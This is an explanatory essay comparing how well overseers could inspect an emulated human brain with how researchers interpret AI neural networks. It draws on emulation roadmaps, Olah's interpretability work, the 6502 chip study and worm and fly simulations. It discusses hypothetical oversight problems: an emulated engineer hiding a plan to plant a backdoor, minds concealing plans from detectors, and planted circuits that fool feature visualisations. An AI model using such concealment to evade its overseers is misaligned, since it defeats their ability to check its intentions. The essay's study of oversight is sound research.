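# Inspecting an emulated brain's internal states compared with interpreting artificial neural networks

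## Emulated brains, trained networks and the claim that one is easier to check

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain, cell by cell, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the idea since at least the 1990s, partly because an emulated person would be software, so whoever runs the hardware could pause the program, copy it, and read any number in its memory. To some writers, this suggests that overseers could check an emulation's loyalties more easily than the aims of an AI system trained from scratch. At least one recent author takes the opposite view. The disagreement is about how to work out what a mind is doing from a complete record of its parts.

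### How an emulation would work

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when enough signals arrive close together in time. It passes signals on through synapses, the junctions between cells. The brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, which vary in strength and change with experience. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and it does not necessarily include the strength of each connection.

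Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap from which most later work starts, divided the task into scanning, modelling and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (or swell the tissue with a gel so that ordinary microscopes can resolve the synapses) and image all of it, which destroys the original. Researchers would then turn the images into a working model, in which each neuron is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing and how strongly a given synapse acts on it. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a single digital neuron with a few synapses needs at least hundreds of these numbers. To run the simulation, a computer calculates every formula for a short time step, perhaps a tenth of a millisecond, passes the resulting spikes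 along the connectome, and repeats. Meanwhile, a simulated body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the original's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for inspection because an overseer who hopes to read an emulation using what neuroscientists have learned from living brains needs its internal workings to match the brain's, and matching behaviour does not guarantee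 that.

### How a trained network works

Engineers took the vocabulary of artificial neural networks from the brain, and not much else. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed function f, so that a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset, and a is the unit's activation, its momentary value while the network processes one input. In a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start from random values and let an optimisation procedure nudge every weight, over and over, in whichever direction makes the output slightly better.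 The result works, and its makers have every number in it on file, but nobody ever wrote down what any of the numbers is for.

djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, likens a finished brain scan to knowledge of a network's weights. That is fair as far as it goes. Synaptic strengths correspond roughly to weights, and spikes to activations. But the weights, together with a short description of how the units connect, fully determine what a network does with an input, while a scan leaves out the rules by which neurons respond and synapses change. There is also the matter of time. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an inspection of them holds good until somebody retrains the model. A brain has no such division between learning and working, and an emulation that passed inspection on Monday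 would be, in its synapses, a slightly different system by Friday. Operators could freeze the synapses, but djbinder expects a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and no longer.

The sizes differ too. Schons counts about a trillion parameters in the leading AI models of late 2025. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, an emulated human brain would need roughly a thousand times as many.

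### Where emulation stands

Human brain emulation remains hypothetical at every stage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses measures about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed. But Schons explains that the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells. Even a perfect record of the simulation would therefore reveal nothing about that person's plans.

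A complete wiring map would not be enough to emulate a brain either. Biologists have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but they still cannot emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine* that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information to simulate a brain.

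If researchers first succeed with an animal of fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. Neuroscientists in general seem more pessimistic. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, by a co-author of a survey of 312 neuroscientists, reports that the typical respondent saw a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and could eventually be uploaded. The median respondent expected human emulation around 2125.

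Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because data from any one brain will almost certainly have gaps that researchers must fill with data from others. Copying a specific person, including their memories and character, is a further and more speculative step. The expectation that early emulations will be generic arguably matters more here than his dates, because much of the case for trusting emulations rests on choosing someone trustworthy to copy, and a generic emulation has no biography to examine.

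### The claim and its reversal

The original proposal was almost an aside in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper is about evolutionary pressure on emulations, particularly groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group needs members it can rely on. Shulman pointed out that all copies of one saved emulation start with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions, so an operator could subject copies to "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of their emulation software" and form a clear picture of where their loyalties lay. Findings from one copy would apply to every other copy of the same saved state, at least at the moment of copying.

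A check of the saved state might not apply to its copies for long. Shulman acknowledged that copies that live through different things may come to value different things. His drastic remedy was for the copies to consent to being deleted after a limited time, before their values had a chance to drift, and replaced with fresh copies of the saved state. The proposal therefore did not claim that an overseer could keep reading a mind as it changed.

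Salamon compared emulations with other kinds of AI in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, whose own paper did not make the comparison. She presented it as part of a wider strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what human minds do. Emulations, she argued, are "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", since they would have human values. Operators could test an emulation, restart it from the beginning, test it again, and then place it in a carefully limited role. The benefit would be more time to work out how to build AGI safely. If a leading project had four years' head start and could run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand subjective years for this work.

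Salamon hedged much of this. She said that moral objections might prevent such testing and that human values have their downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers. She was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive first, because the same advances in brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. She also compared the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part disturbs the rest. She used the comparison to argue that emulations would struggle to improve themselves, but tangled code is also hard to read.

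In the 2026 memo, djbinder doubts that an emulated human would deserve more trust than an AI system, partly because "We have much greater visibility into the internal states of LLMs" (large language models), and partly because developers will have spent far more effort on designing, aligning and testing those models. The memo contains no further argument for the claim about visibility. The claim is trivially true in 2026, since there are language models to inspect and no human emulations, but it is much less obvious as a prediction about a world with both. An emulation's operators could read every simulated neuron just as a laboratory can read every activation.

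The memo's other objections are harder to dismiss. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a small variation in a single gene can measurably affect how a person thinks. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses might therefore be recognisable but have an altered personality, which djbinder compares to the effects of chronic drug exposure. If so, the good character of the person who was scanned is weak evidence about the character of the emulation. djbinder also estimates, in a rough calculation made with the help of an AI model, that an emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour to run. At the central figure of $40,000, a thousand hours of staged situations would cost $40 million, so cost might prevent the testing from being exhaustive.

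### What an overseer would want to know

Checking a mind involves several tasks, some harder than others. Suppose an emulated engineer looks after the control software of a power grid. Her overseers might ask what she is thinking now, for example whether she is thinking about the fault on the northern line. They might ask what she intends, including whether she plans to leave herself a hidden way back into the system. They might also ask what she would do in a situation she has not yet met, such as a stranger offering to copy her to a computer beyond her employer's reach. If she has never considered such an offer, there is no thought or plan to find, and the answer lies, if anywhere, in the vast number of synaptic strengths that jointly determine how she would react.

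The same questions arise for a language model in the same job. Its activations carry information about what it is processing and any plan it is forming, while its weights hold tendencies it has not yet had occasion to show. Shulman referred to "loyalties", and loyalty is mostly a disposition to act in a certain way if tempted. An employee can be loyal without thinking about loyalty at the time. Presumably this is why Shulman wanted staged situations as well as direct observation.

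To answer any question by looking inside, somebody has to record the relevant variables, translate the record into a statement such as "she is planning to copy the access key", and check the translation against cases where they know the truth from another source. Recording may be the easiest step. If neurons across the engineer's brain fired about once a second, one second of her life would yield roughly a hundred billion spikes, none of them labelled.

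Validation is difficult for a different reason. To trust a detector of disloyal plans, an overseer needs to test it on confirmed examples, but a mind with such a plan has good reason to hide it. The overseer could ask a cooperative subject to pretend, but a pretended plan may differ from a real one in exactly the features the detector responds to.

Neither side of the dispute says much about these later steps. Shulman's "direct observation" covers recording but not how anyone would infer a loyalty from the software's state. djbinder's "visibility" has the same gap, unless djbinder means it to include existing methods for interpreting language models. In that case the claim is about translation, and evidence can count for or against it. An emulation looks strongest on recording, because its operators would have on disk data that neuroscientists have never managed to collect from a living human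 brain.

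## What full read access to an emulated brain would contain

Chris Olah studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, which he thinks is much easier than neuroscience. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages, including that he can record every unit and look up every weight. An emulation falls between the artificial networks and living brains he compared, since it has the organisation of a brain but exists as a computer file. His list therefore helps separate the difficulties of working with living tissue from those that come from how brains are organised.

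### Olah's list applied to an emulation

Olah can record the response of every unit in an artificial network to as many inputs as he likes, but neuroscientists are far from being able to do this with a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest recordings from mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain, and rely on fluorescent indicators that are too slow to show single spikes in many kinds of cell. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but they record only hundreds to a few thousand cells at once. An emulation's operators could record every neuron at full time resolution.

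Olah adds that his recordings have no noise, that artificial synapses do not weaken with use, and that the neurons have not changed when he comes back to them. Only the lack of noise clearly holds for an emulation. Synapses in a brain weaken briefly after heavy use, and a faithful emulation would reproduce this. It would also learn, so its neurons would change between recordings. If operators showed the emulated engineer a million photographs, a fairly ordinary number of test images for an artificial network, at one a second, she would experience eleven and a half days of viewing, which would change her brain. To keep earlier photographs from affecting the measurements, the operators would have to restore her from the same saved state before each new one.

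An emulation also has weights, as an artificial network does. Unlike a connectome, a working emulation must include a strength for every connection, but the accuracy of those strengths depends on the people who supplied them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons. Shiu's group, which built the model, took the sign of each connection (whether it excites or inhibits the next cell) from predictions about which chemical the neuron releases. For the strength, they counted synapses and multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain, which they tuned until sugar-sensing cells produced the right response in one feeding neuron. The model's weights therefore reflect those assumptions. This matters less to an overseer than to a biologist, because the overseer wants to check the emulation, which runs on those weights whether or not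 they match the real brain.

An emulation would lose an advantage that artificial networks get from repetition. Networks that process images usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so thousands of units are copies of one another. Olah thinks people underrate how much this helps. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier he has studied closely, have only about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a small team to look at each. Language models have a version of this advantage, because they use the same weights to process every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Brains have some repetition too. The fly's visual system consists of repeating columns, and another group of modellers used a detailed map of a small region to build a network of 45,000 neurons across 721 columns.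 *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes the cortex and cerebellum as growing by replicating repetitive modules. In a human cortex, however, experience has set the synapses of each module separately, so an overseer who understands one module cannot assume that she understands its neighbour.

Olah uses optimised inputs to find out what a unit detects. He starts with an image of random noise and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation. He takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Whatever appears in the finished picture made the unit respond more, so a complete dog's head suggests that the unit detects whole heads rather than just ears. However, later researchers showed that someone who plants a small extra circuit in a network can make these pictures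 show almost anything.

A gradient exists only if a slight change in the input produces a slight change in the output. A spiking neuron does not work like that. Its output s depends on whether its voltage v has reached a threshold θ:

s = 1 if v ≥ θ, and s = 0 if v < θ

Below the threshold, a small rise in voltage doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the optimiser which way to adjust. At the threshold, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Researchers who train spiking networks get round this by treating the jump as a steep but smooth slope when they calculate gradients. This often works, but the resulting gradient is approximate, and they must carry it back through every time step. One second of activity at a tenth of a millisecond per step takes 10,000 steps, over which small errors can grow. The model of the fly's visual columns avoids the problem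 because its neurons do not spike.

Operators could also optimise images without gradients from the emulation. Neuroscientists already train an artificial network to predict a living neuron's responses, then optimise images for that stand-in. Olah is wary of this because the images may contain things that excite the stand-in but don't affect the real neuron. With an emulation, operators could remove parts of an image and rerun the emulation from the same saved state until they knew which parts affected the neuron. The technique would still work, but more slowly than on an artificial network.

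Interventions used on artificial networks carry over to an emulated brain almost unchanged. Biologists can switch selected neurons on and off with light, but this usually requires genetically modifying the animals and getting light to the right cells. In software, an operator overwrites a number. Olah mentions an image generator that stopped drawing trees when researchers disabled certain units, and a game-playing agent that could no longer detect one enemy but kept its other skills. Shiu's group silenced neurons in the fly model and compared the results with real flies whose corresponding neurons they had silenced genetically. In an emulation that learns, the rest of the brain would start adjusting as soon as an operator changed something, so the cleanest measurements would come immediately after the change.

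Finally, many people can study the same artificial network. Olah and his colleagues all know one particular unit in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and they use such units as starting points for exploring the rest of the network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron loses access to it when the probe is removed or the animal dies. Laboratories could share a saved emulation as they share a network, if its owner and the emulated person agreed, although starting points found in one brain might be of little use in another. Olah adds that his experiments avoid the moral questions raised by work on laboratory animals. Experiments on an emulated human would presumably raise harder moral questions than experiments on mice.

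### Variables other than spikes

Even a perfect record of an emulation's spikes would leave out most of what determines its next thought. A cell's response to incoming spikes also depends on other variables, which change at very different speeds.

| Variable | What it determines | How quickly it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage in each part of a neuron | How close the cell is to firing | Milliseconds or less |
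| Short-term state of a synapse | Whether recent use has briefly strengthened or weakened it | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
| Neuromodulator levels | How readily whole groups of neurons respond and learn | Seconds to hours |
| Long-term strength of a synapse | Skills, associations and memories | Minutes to hours |
| Wiring | Which cells can affect which | Days to weeks |

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that alter the behaviour of many neurons at once. They help regulate mood, alertness and motivation, so an overseer would want to know about them, but modellers tend to leave them out. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals and that biologists have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Shiu's fly model includes the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin but represents them as ordinary excitatory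 cells, so it contains no dopamine level to read.

This simplification omits some of what dopamine neurons do. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, writes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. They assess different aspects of the animal's internal state, and each kind signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. If a human emulation contained a similar simplification, its operators could record every variable in the program and still learn little about what the person found rewarding.

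Full read access means access to whatever the modellers chose to represent. A model that divides each neuron into compartments records what happens in the cell's separate branches, where some of its computing may take place, but a model that gives each neuron a single voltage does not. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale where neuromodulation ranges from none, through a single chemical such as dopamine, to several systems that interact with feedback.

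Testers might notice if an emulation left out a chemical the brain needs, because the emulation should then behave differently from the original person. But if the modellers had adjusted the remaining parameters until the behaviour matched, another part of the emulation might have taken over the chemical's role, and an overseer who relied on studies of living people would inspect the wrong part.

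### Synapses that change while the mind thinks

Long-term memory depends on plasticity, the way synapses change with experience. Continued firing can keep a telephone number in mind for half a minute, but recalling it after the firing stops requires a lasting change in the cells. An emulation with fixed synapses could recall its childhood and hold a short conversation, but it would not remember the conversation afterwards. Most brain simulations so far have fixed synapses.

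An emulation with frozen synapses would be easier to inspect, but it would not suit a power company whose emulated engineer has to remember this morning's fault report. A language model can work with fixed weights because it can reread the text of the conversation so far, and overseers can read that text too. The engineer's memory of the report would instead be stored as changes to her synapses, which overseers could not read as text.

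Suppose an emulated person decides on Monday that on Friday she will leave herself a hidden way into the grid's software. She spends most of the time in between thinking about other things, while the plan remains stored in altered synapses. A complete record of Wednesday's spikes might contain no trace of it. Overseers would have to find the plan in the synaptic strengths without knowing how synapses encode a plan.

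Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could read memories from a static map of synaptic connections. The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections* introduces a panel discussion of the question, held at a satellite event of a Society for Neuroscience conference and hosted by the podcast Brain Inspired. In the podcast's transcript, one speaker says the field is "very divided", since some think the textbooks already imply that memories are readable in this way and others consider the brain too complex. An emulation's overseers would have more than a static map, because they would also know the strength of each synapse and could run the system to see what it remembered.

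Overseers could also compare the emulation's synapses on Monday with those on Friday, which is impossible with a living brain because the scan destroys it. The comparison would show which connections had changed and would include traces of everything else that happened that week, from a film the emulated person watched to a slight improvement at reading circuit diagrams. If many memories share the same synapses, as most neuroscientists believe, overseers could not simply assign each change to a single memory.

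Overseers would need to know the rule by which synapses change as well as their current strengths, because two emulations with identical synapses could develop different habits within days if their rules differed. The meaning of recorded activity may also shift, because in living brains the neurons that respond to a given thing can change over days or weeks.

### How much data there would be

A record of a spike needs to contain only which neuron fired and when. To give each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 binary digits. Six bytes hold 48, which leaves 11 for the time, enough to place the spike to within half a millisecond in a given second. If neurons fire once a second on average, the record grows by

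86 × 10⁹ neurons × 1 spike per second × 6 bytes ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹ bytes per second,

or about half a terabyte. That is some 45 petabytes for each day the emulation lives through, and twice as much if the average firing rate turns out to be two a second. For comparison, a doctoral student at Harvard described in the magazine Nautilus how recordings from the visual parts of rats' brains had filled 48 terabytes. The emulation's spikes would take up that much space in a minute and a half.

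The synapses need more storage. Recording which cells a synapse joins, along with its position, type and strength, takes around 100 bits, so 170 trillion synapses come to about 2 petabytes. The raw images of the brain would take about a million times more, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. But the synapses keep changing, so a single copy is not enough. Copying them every hour would produce slightly more data than the spikes do, and copying them every second would produce about four thousand times as much as the spikes. Recording one voltage per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, at two bytes each, would add another 1.7 petabytes a second.

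Operators need not store all of this. A program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will repeat the same steps, provided that its random numbers and the order of its arithmetic are also fixed. Operators could save an occasional copy of the emulation, along with a full record of its inputs, and later recompute any variable they wanted. This would require rerunning the emulation from a saved copy, and the emulated person would presumably live through that period again.

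Language models produce far less data. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, and engineers call the length of the list the width. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At two bytes a number, a record of its activations for one token takes

126 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 4.1 million bytes.

Including the intermediate results inside each layer would make this several times larger. Without them, one second of an emulated brain's spikes takes up as much space as the model's activations over roughly 125,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The model's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and they need to be stored only once.

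### Why readable weights have not been enough

The amount of data is not the main difficulty, since anyone with access to a language model can read its weights, yet researchers still do not understand these models very well. Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Marblestone as an objection to mapping brains in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview for his podcast. Patel said researchers had used the weights to explain some very basic pattern matching, but not why the models are intelligent. He argued that a wiring map is the equivalent of the weights, so it is not obvious why it should reveal more.

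Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a computer can run but which no longer contains the programmer's names or comments. Understanding such a program requires reverse engineering it. A brain may well be harder to reverse engineer. Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out that many neurons have thousands of partners, often far away. Dividing 170 trillion synapses among 86 billion neurons gives about 2,000 outgoing connections each, so a signal that passes through three synapses has up to eight billion possible routes. Neuroscientists who tried their methods on a microprocessor struggled to work out what it was doing, even though they could see every transistor. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, the Harvard researcher with the 48 terabytes was similarly unsure whether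 understanding had kept pace with the size of the datasets.

Marblestone disputes part of Patel's premise. He thinks we understand language models in one important sense, because we know their architecture, learning rule, starting weights and training data. He doubts that anyone will ever fully describe what the learned weights do. A network trained to predict something as complicated as stock prices will be correspondingly complicated inside. He wants to describe the brain in terms of its design and is content to leave the learned details unexplained. He told Patel, "I don't need to understand how it computes 'Golden Gate Bridge.'"

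Patel replied that engineers know a language model's design from having built it, not from its weights. Since nobody built the brain, Marblestone hopes to recover its design from the wiring, which would narrow down the possibilities. A map with the cells and molecules labelled could show how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the hearing areas in the same way as to the visual ones. Neuroscientists do not know these basic facts, and finding them one experiment at a time is slow. Marblestone concedes that a researcher who started from the wiring alone, without candidate theories to test, would not learn the brain's learning algorithm.

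He takes the design he expects to find largely from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, by Byrnes, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of it and includes the cortex, and a much smaller steering subsystem. In the theory, as Marblestone's essay in Asterisk explains it, evolution has mostly hardwired the steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, to produce instinctive reactions and the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns. Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors between the two subsystems, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one hardwired reaction, such as flinching or crying, from the cortex's current activity.

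If such predictors exist, they could be very useful to an overseer, who could interpret each one's activity from the reaction it forecasts. While the emulated engineer considered a stranger's offer to copy her to another computer, the overseer might see dread or temptation, though not the details of a plan. But Marblestone himself calls the theory behind these predictors far from validated in its details, and the evidence for it is indirect. For example, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reports that the deep structures have the greatest variety of cell types, as one would expect if evolution had put its specific instructions there.

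The map that could test the theory does not exist either. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal by Marblestone and Andrew Payne for the think tank IFP's series on AI, acknowledges that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. It asks the United States government for $150 million to map the brains of five small mammals. Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology, and Marblestone's organisation set it up, so Payne and Marblestone both have an interest in the claim that wiring will reveal the design.

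Even if they are right, the answer is more useful to someone designing an AI system, who wants to know how brains come to care about other people, than to someone checking an emulation, who wants to know what one particular emulated engineer intends. Those intentions depend heavily on the learned details that Marblestone is willing to leave aside. The makers of a language model also have an advantage because they have records of its architecture and training procedure. An emulation's operators would have the equations for its neurons and synapses, but they might still not know what those equations had been training the brain to do.

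## Chips and small brains whose parts can all be observed

Researchers already have something close to full read access to an old computer chip, the nervous systems of a worm and a fly, and the simulations that biologists have built from those nervous systems. People designed the chip and therefore understand it completely. Researchers can use these systems to test whether observing every part of a system is enough to understand it.

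### A microprocessor under neuroscientists' methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the MOS 6502 processor as if it were an animal's brain. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A simulator built from this map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip loading three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviours. They then applied the methods that graduate students in neuroscience learn.

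The neuroscientists knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineers already have one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. The arithmetic unit might then add the numbers in two registers, which each store one byte, and write back the result. Engineers can also explain the adder in terms of its logic gates, and each gate in terms of its few transistors. None of the neuroscientists' methods recovered this description.

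| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a value and ones that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game |
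| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | These transistors have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
| Comparing the switching of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group, as in brains | The parts interact in very simple ways |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differed between regions and looked like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
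| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator (the register that collects results) | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
| Compressing the activity of all transistors into six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

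The removals are the most misleading of these results. Each transistor does some small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need while loading, but the removals make it look like a Donkey Kong transistor. Similarly, if overseers silenced groups of neurons in the emulated engineer until she stopped planning, they might have found the cells that hold her plans, or just cells that keep her awake.

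The compressed patterns look more encouraging because they matched signals that the chip uses. But Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns by comparing each one with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has such a list for the plans in a human brain.

One objection to comparing a brain with a processor is that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Jonas and Kording accept that this calls for caution, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has few parts, all of one type, and it does exactly the same thing each time. I think the narrowness of the experiments is a more serious objection.

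The chip only loaded its games, and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single sum. Biologists can rarely get an animal's brain to do one thing at a time, and an emulation's operators could solve only part of this problem. They could replay the same moment as often as they liked, but the emulated engineer would still be seeing, remembering and perhaps wondering about the experiment all at once.

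The study therefore shows that standard analyses fail on a busy system, but not whether a cleverer experimenter could reverse engineer the chip. Some biologists have taken it as a warning about their own fields. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, compares the chip to gene regulation, where researchers also have a lot of data but no satisfying account of the mechanism.

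Even with the engineers' description of the chip, an overseer would not know which game it is running, because the description is the same for every game. To find out, someone has to read the program, which sits in memory in a documented code. A brain has no separate program to read, because the synapses that store what the engineer has learned are also part of what does her thinking.

### A worm with a complete wiring map

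Biologists have come about as close to observing a whole nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans* as they have in any animal. They have had its wiring map for decades and can recognise the same neurons from one worm to the next.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the map predicts which neurons affect which. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light would activate a single neuron and active neurons would glow. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs showed reliable signalling.

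The group then simulated the same experiment using connection strengths from the wiring map. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons showed no signalling, while others responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost nothing. The fit remained poor even after the group adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to match the measurements as closely as possible.

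Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without wires. They release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. When the group activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded even though, based on the wiring, they should have stayed silent. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. The results come from immobilised worms of an engineered strain that crawls much more slowly than normal. Randi and colleagues also note that drifting molecules may matter less in a large brain.

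These findings matter more for building an emulation than for inspecting a finished one, because any wireless signals in the program would be variables that operators could read. Operators could also repeat the worm experiment in software. Activating each of a human brain's 86 billion neurons once, at 30-second intervals, would take about 82,000 years of emulated time, although copies could share the work. The worms' responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition, presumably because the animal's state and recent history matter, so a map that operators made while the engineer was calm might not hold when she was frightened.

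Simulations of the worm have since improved, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with its wiring and a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real worm does. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* presents a more recent model of a core group of neurons that control crawling. When the model's neurons receive no input, those for moving forward settle at a higher level of activity than those for reversing, so the network is biased towards going forward. This is a small example of finding a disposition by examining a system at rest, as an overseer would like to do. But the researchers already knew which neurons drive the worm forward and which reverse it.

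### Predictions from a simulated fly

The fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and its simulation has passed harder tests. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) asked which neurons cause a fly to extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with, when it tastes sugar. They knew which cells detect sugar and that the motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis, so they could activate the sugar-detecting cells in software, stimulate or silence other neurons one at a time, and see whether MN9 fired.

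The wiring mattered. When the sugar cells fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one out of a hundred after the group shuffled the strengths at random.

To test the predictions in living flies, the group used light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also did. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the types, but so few had an effect that predicting "no" for all of them would have been right 87 percent of the time. Across all 164 predictions that the group could test, 91 percent were correct. Without this experiment the figure is 84 percent, which is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

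Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste cells called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these cells suppressed feeding, although they could not fully suppress the response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both results.

Another prediction concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses, so judging by the wiring map, both should activate it. In the model, only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same. The researchers traced the difference in the model to three inhibitory neurons. When they silenced these in the model, the second group could activate the target neuron too. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly, but it is specific enough to test, because it identifies the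 neurons responsible and predicts the effect of silencing them.

The group could often identify why the model failed. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so the model cannot show the effect of inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active. This may be why it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, the wireless signals that the worm's map leaves out.

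### Virtual flies with bodies

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, with a display of its brain activity alongside. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, a co-founder called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

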